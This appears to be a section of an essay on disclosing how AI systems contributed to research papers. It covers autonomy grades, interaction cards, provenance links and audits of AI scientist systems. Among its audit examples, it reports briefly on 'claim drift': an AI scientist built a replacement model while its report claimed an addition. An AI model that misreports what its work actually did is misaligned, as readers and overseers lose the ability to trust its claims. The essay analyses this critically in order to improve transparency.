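Readers would want the raw text, the number of attempts and the marked changes, but none of the edited papers comes with all three. The two companies that released mathematical results were more open about proofs than about drafts. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a theorem is true, but readers still have to guess how much of the work the AI did. Credit also varies within one company. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits a November result to an Anthropic mathematician who had Claude's help, whereas Anthropic credited the December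 paper to the model. Both credits may be accurate, but they don't show on their own how the human contributions differed.

### Grades for autonomy, and interaction cards

Google DeepMind has proposed a common way to describe such contributions, in which each result gets a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. The proposal appears in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), where Feng, Trinh and colleagues present Aletheia, a system that writes, checks and revises proofs. They point out that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that mathematicians may exaggerate too, because a large role for AI attracts publicity.

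| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| H: people produced the core mathematics | 0: negligible novelty |
| C: people and AI both made essential contributions | 1: minor novelty |
| A: AI produced the core mathematics without essential human help | 2: publishable in a research journal |
| | 3: major advance |
| | 4: landmark breakthrough |

The two scales keep an impressive process from making a small result look important. Feng and colleagues give an A2 to a paper that calculates certain constants in geometry, and only A0 or A1 to Aletheia's solutions of Erdős problems.

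The grades are harder to apply than to define. The paper gives an A0 to the solution of Erdős problem 935, but elsewhere it lists that solution as a rediscovery of a published one and does not claim it is new. A reader who saw only the grade would not know about the earlier solution. The paper also has a sentence about four autonomous solutions that names five problems, including 935.

The grades also leave out most of the editing that matters for curated reports. People wrote the final versions of all the papers, starting from Aletheia's output, because they believe only humans can take responsibility for a paper. The A2 paper still counts as autonomous, since people contributed only the questions and the exposition. This way of grading works fairly well for a theorem, which stays the same if the paper is given a new title. But the meaning of the Kosmos finding depends on how someone interprets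 a bend in a line, so its exposition is part of the discovery.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) offers a scale that might suit such cases better. It has five levels, from no AI involvement to fully autonomous research, and a researcher can use different levels for different tasks in one project. A curated report could have a high level for the data analysis and a low one for the titles.

Feng and colleagues also propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists in order what people asked or contributed and what the AI returned, with links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the A2 paper has three human questions and three correct solutions. In another card, people asked for a difficult extension of a theorem, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and people worked out the details with simpler proofs. For results graded C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing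 at least the raw prompts and outputs that contain the essential new insights.

The Kosmos curation would fit on a card of this kind:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| People | Supplied the neuron data, the pseudotime and the objective |
| Kosmos | Analysed the data and wrote reports after iterations 8 and 35 |
| People | Preferred the first report and wrote new titles and summaries |
| Kosmos | Wrote the final report from the new text and all the trajectories |

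Four lines are enough to correct the impression that the report came straight from the system. The two earlier reports and the text that people wrote are still missing, and the links to raw prompts and outputs would add them.

A card can still mislead, because it shows the path that succeeded and because condensing a long conversation into a few lines means choosing what to leave out. In the project with the outline, the mathematicians gave the same prompt to other models, and only Aletheia's answer was useful. Feng and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but the card omits it. They also describe their interactions as clean enough for cards, yet elsewhere call one of the same exchanges "too messy to replicate exactly".

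The paper's account of the Erdős problems is a better model for reporting the number of attempts. Aletheia tried 700 problems and returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these, found 63 technically correct, and judged that only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. Some of the 13 were already in the literature. The 13 make up 6.5 percent of the gradable solutions, but less than 2 percent of the problems tried. With all the counts, readers can calculate the rate they need. The mathematicians corrected minor inaccuracies "in some cases" but don't report how many.

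### How provenance records work

A provenance record links each claim to the code, data or source behind it, and each edit to whoever made it. Current systems trace claims much better than they trace edits.

Kosmos attaches its links to individual statements as citations, while The Agentic Scientist keeps its own in a map from claims to sources. Programs check that the map's links are present and the manuscript is complete. The audit agent works on a read-only copy, so it can't alter the evidence. Numerical claims must trace back to result files. A summary of the system's memory may guide interpretation but can't serve as evidence for a number.

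*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that starts its record with the research idea. It turns each idea into a "validation contract" that lists the required comparisons and outputs. One set of agents carries out the work, and another inspects it before the next stage can begin. If the evidence is weak or incomplete, the system repairs the work or narrows the conclusion. The failed checks and repairs stay in the record, so readers can see how the system reached the final claim as well as the evidence for it.

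The record has to support three links:

- **Evidence to idea:** the cited source says what the research idea attributes to it.
- **Idea to implementation:** the code tests the method that the report describes.
- **Experiment to claim:** the results support the claim's scope, certainty and explanation.

Wang and colleagues call an unresolved mismatch "claim drift". In one example, The AI Scientist-v2 proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. A correct score for the replacement would not support a claim about the addition.

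The audit covered XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. The table adds up the counts across the tasks and links. A claim can appear more than once because the audit checks each link separately.

| System | Links checked | Supported | Confirmed mismatches | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 333 | 3 | 26 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 54 | 1 | 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 40 | 6 | 65 |
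| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 64 | 7 | 51 |

The systems differed most in the share of links that auditors could not verify (last column), which was 7 percent for XCIENTIST and 42 to 59 percent for the others. Confirmed mismatches were rare for every system, and EvoScientist had only one. The paper's "audit claim drift rate" adds unverifiable links to confirmed mismatches, so a headline about lower claim drift could give the impression that the other systems made many more false claims. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the difference comes from missing records. They also developed XCIENTIST, and designed it to keep the records that they check in the audit.

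King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that AI scientists need "complete provenance" and formal scientific records. An early example is Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics that King helped develop. It stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each. A curated report could similarly link its prose to a formal version of each claim that software can read. If an editor changed "follows" to "causes" in the prose, a program could flag that it no longer matched the formal claim.

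### Tracing the breakpoint

The breakpoint in the Kosmos report shows how far such links can take a reader:

1. The paper's text puts the breakpoint at 0.58 on the pseudotime axis.
2. The figure caption attributes the analysis to trajectory 26.
3. The notebook for that trajectory contains the code that fitted the line with a bend.
4. The methods section gives the unrounded value, 0.5754, and names the ten proteins in the score.
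5. Links lead to five further trajectories in which the data-analysis agent tested the same claim.

With the protein data that Foiani and colleagues later deposited, a reader could run the calculation again. The number is therefore well documented.

The paper's next claim is that the matrix fails after tau accumulates. This also depends on the point where most pools become tau-positive, which the text gives as "around 0.5" without citing a trajectory. A reader can estimate that point from the colours of the dots in the plot. The remaining assumption is that a bend in the line marks the moment when the matrix fails, and no calculation could establish that.

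The heading "Temporal ordering of disease-related events" is even harder to trace. It could be too broad even if every number beneath it were correct and fully linked, because a citation shows only that evidence exists for a statement, not that the statement should be the heading. The same trajectory, with the same links, could support a heading about a possible change in slope.

Links can also lead to the wrong place. In the main text, Discovery 1 is about metabolism in cooled mouse brains and Discovery 3 is about networks of neurons. The supplement that lists the objectives given to Kosmos swaps the two. A careful reader would notice because the subjects are so different. Two runs on the same dataset would be much easier to confuse, so each link should include an identifier for the exact run and report version.

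### What a correct record can leave out

Provenance links lead from a published claim back to its evidence, so they can't lead readers to a claim that somebody removed. The notebooks therefore don't solve the problem of the iteration 35 report. A reader could follow every citation in the consolidated report without learning that the system had once written a different account.

Formal proofs have the same limit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before the new algorithm in OpenAI's 3-SAT paper does anything other than try every possibility. OpenAI's paper does not state this size. For the algorithm in the main text, the problem needs at least 2 to the power of 10 billion variables, which is more than any computer could store. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. But a reader who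 saw only "a faster way to solve 3-SAT" might expect a practical benefit.

Szeider also found that the Lean proof covers a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. "Verified in Lean" is therefore accurate for the refutation but not for the exact speed stated in the paper. A successful computer check doesn't reveal this difference, so a reader has to compare the formal statement with the prose to notice it.

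### What a full disclosure would contain

For a curated report, a full disclosure would have to cover the history of the text as well as the evidence for its claims.

| Item | What readers could find out |
|---|---|
| The raw reports, including rejected ones | Whether people replaced one finding with another |
| A marked comparison of the raw and published text | Which claims changed |
| The full prompt for any regenerated text | Whether a person supplied the conclusion |
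| The number of runs and reports, including abandoned ones | How much selection could have inflated the result |
| The selection rule, and when people set it | Whether they chose the rule before seeing the results |
| Who made each claim-changing edit, and why | Whether the editor had relevant expertise or an interest in the outcome |

The reason for an edit matters because the same change can correct a claim or exaggerate it. An invented log entry for the Kosmos report might read: "Title: 'breakpoint' changed to 'possible breakpoint'. Editor: neuroscientist on the project. Reason: the test cannot rule out a gradual curve. Evidence: trajectory 26." A specialist who disagreed with the change could check the stated reason against trajectory 26.

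A marked comparison is less useful for a regenerated report, because almost every sentence will be different. The laboratory should instead mark the differences between the machine's titles and summaries and the ones people wrote to replace them. It could then publish the regenerated report beside the earlier one.

Software can mark changes automatically, so most of the work in recording edits is explaining them. If editors change 100 passages and 15 of those changes affect a claim, explaining all 100 at three minutes each would take five hours, while explaining only the 15 would take 45 minutes. The shorter option relies on editors to recognise which changes affect a claim, but publishing the marked text as well would let readers find any that the editors missed.

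Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for some projects. Raw reports may contain unpublished data, details about patients or tissue donors, or plans for a product. Edison Scientific, for instance, couldn't release the neuron data before the London group had published its own paper. A laboratory could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each raw report, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. When the laboratory later released the reports, readers could confirm that they were the original files. The hashes would not prove that the laboratory had listed every report, so the laboratory would still have to state how many there were.

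A full disclosure also takes time to read. Claude produced 31 million tokens, or pieces of text, in its work on the zeta function. If each token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,550 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work. Raw text can be hard to follow even when it is short enough to read. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, "so poorly written". Readers are better off with an edited version of such a paper, as long as they can get the original.

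Laboratories could therefore disclose at three levels of detail. An interaction card on the first page would show all readers what people contributed, and those who want to rely on a particular claim could consult the marked text. The raw reports and trajectories could stay in an archive, which few people would open unless a claim was in dispute. Tests by Luo and colleagues suggest that software can help search such an archive.
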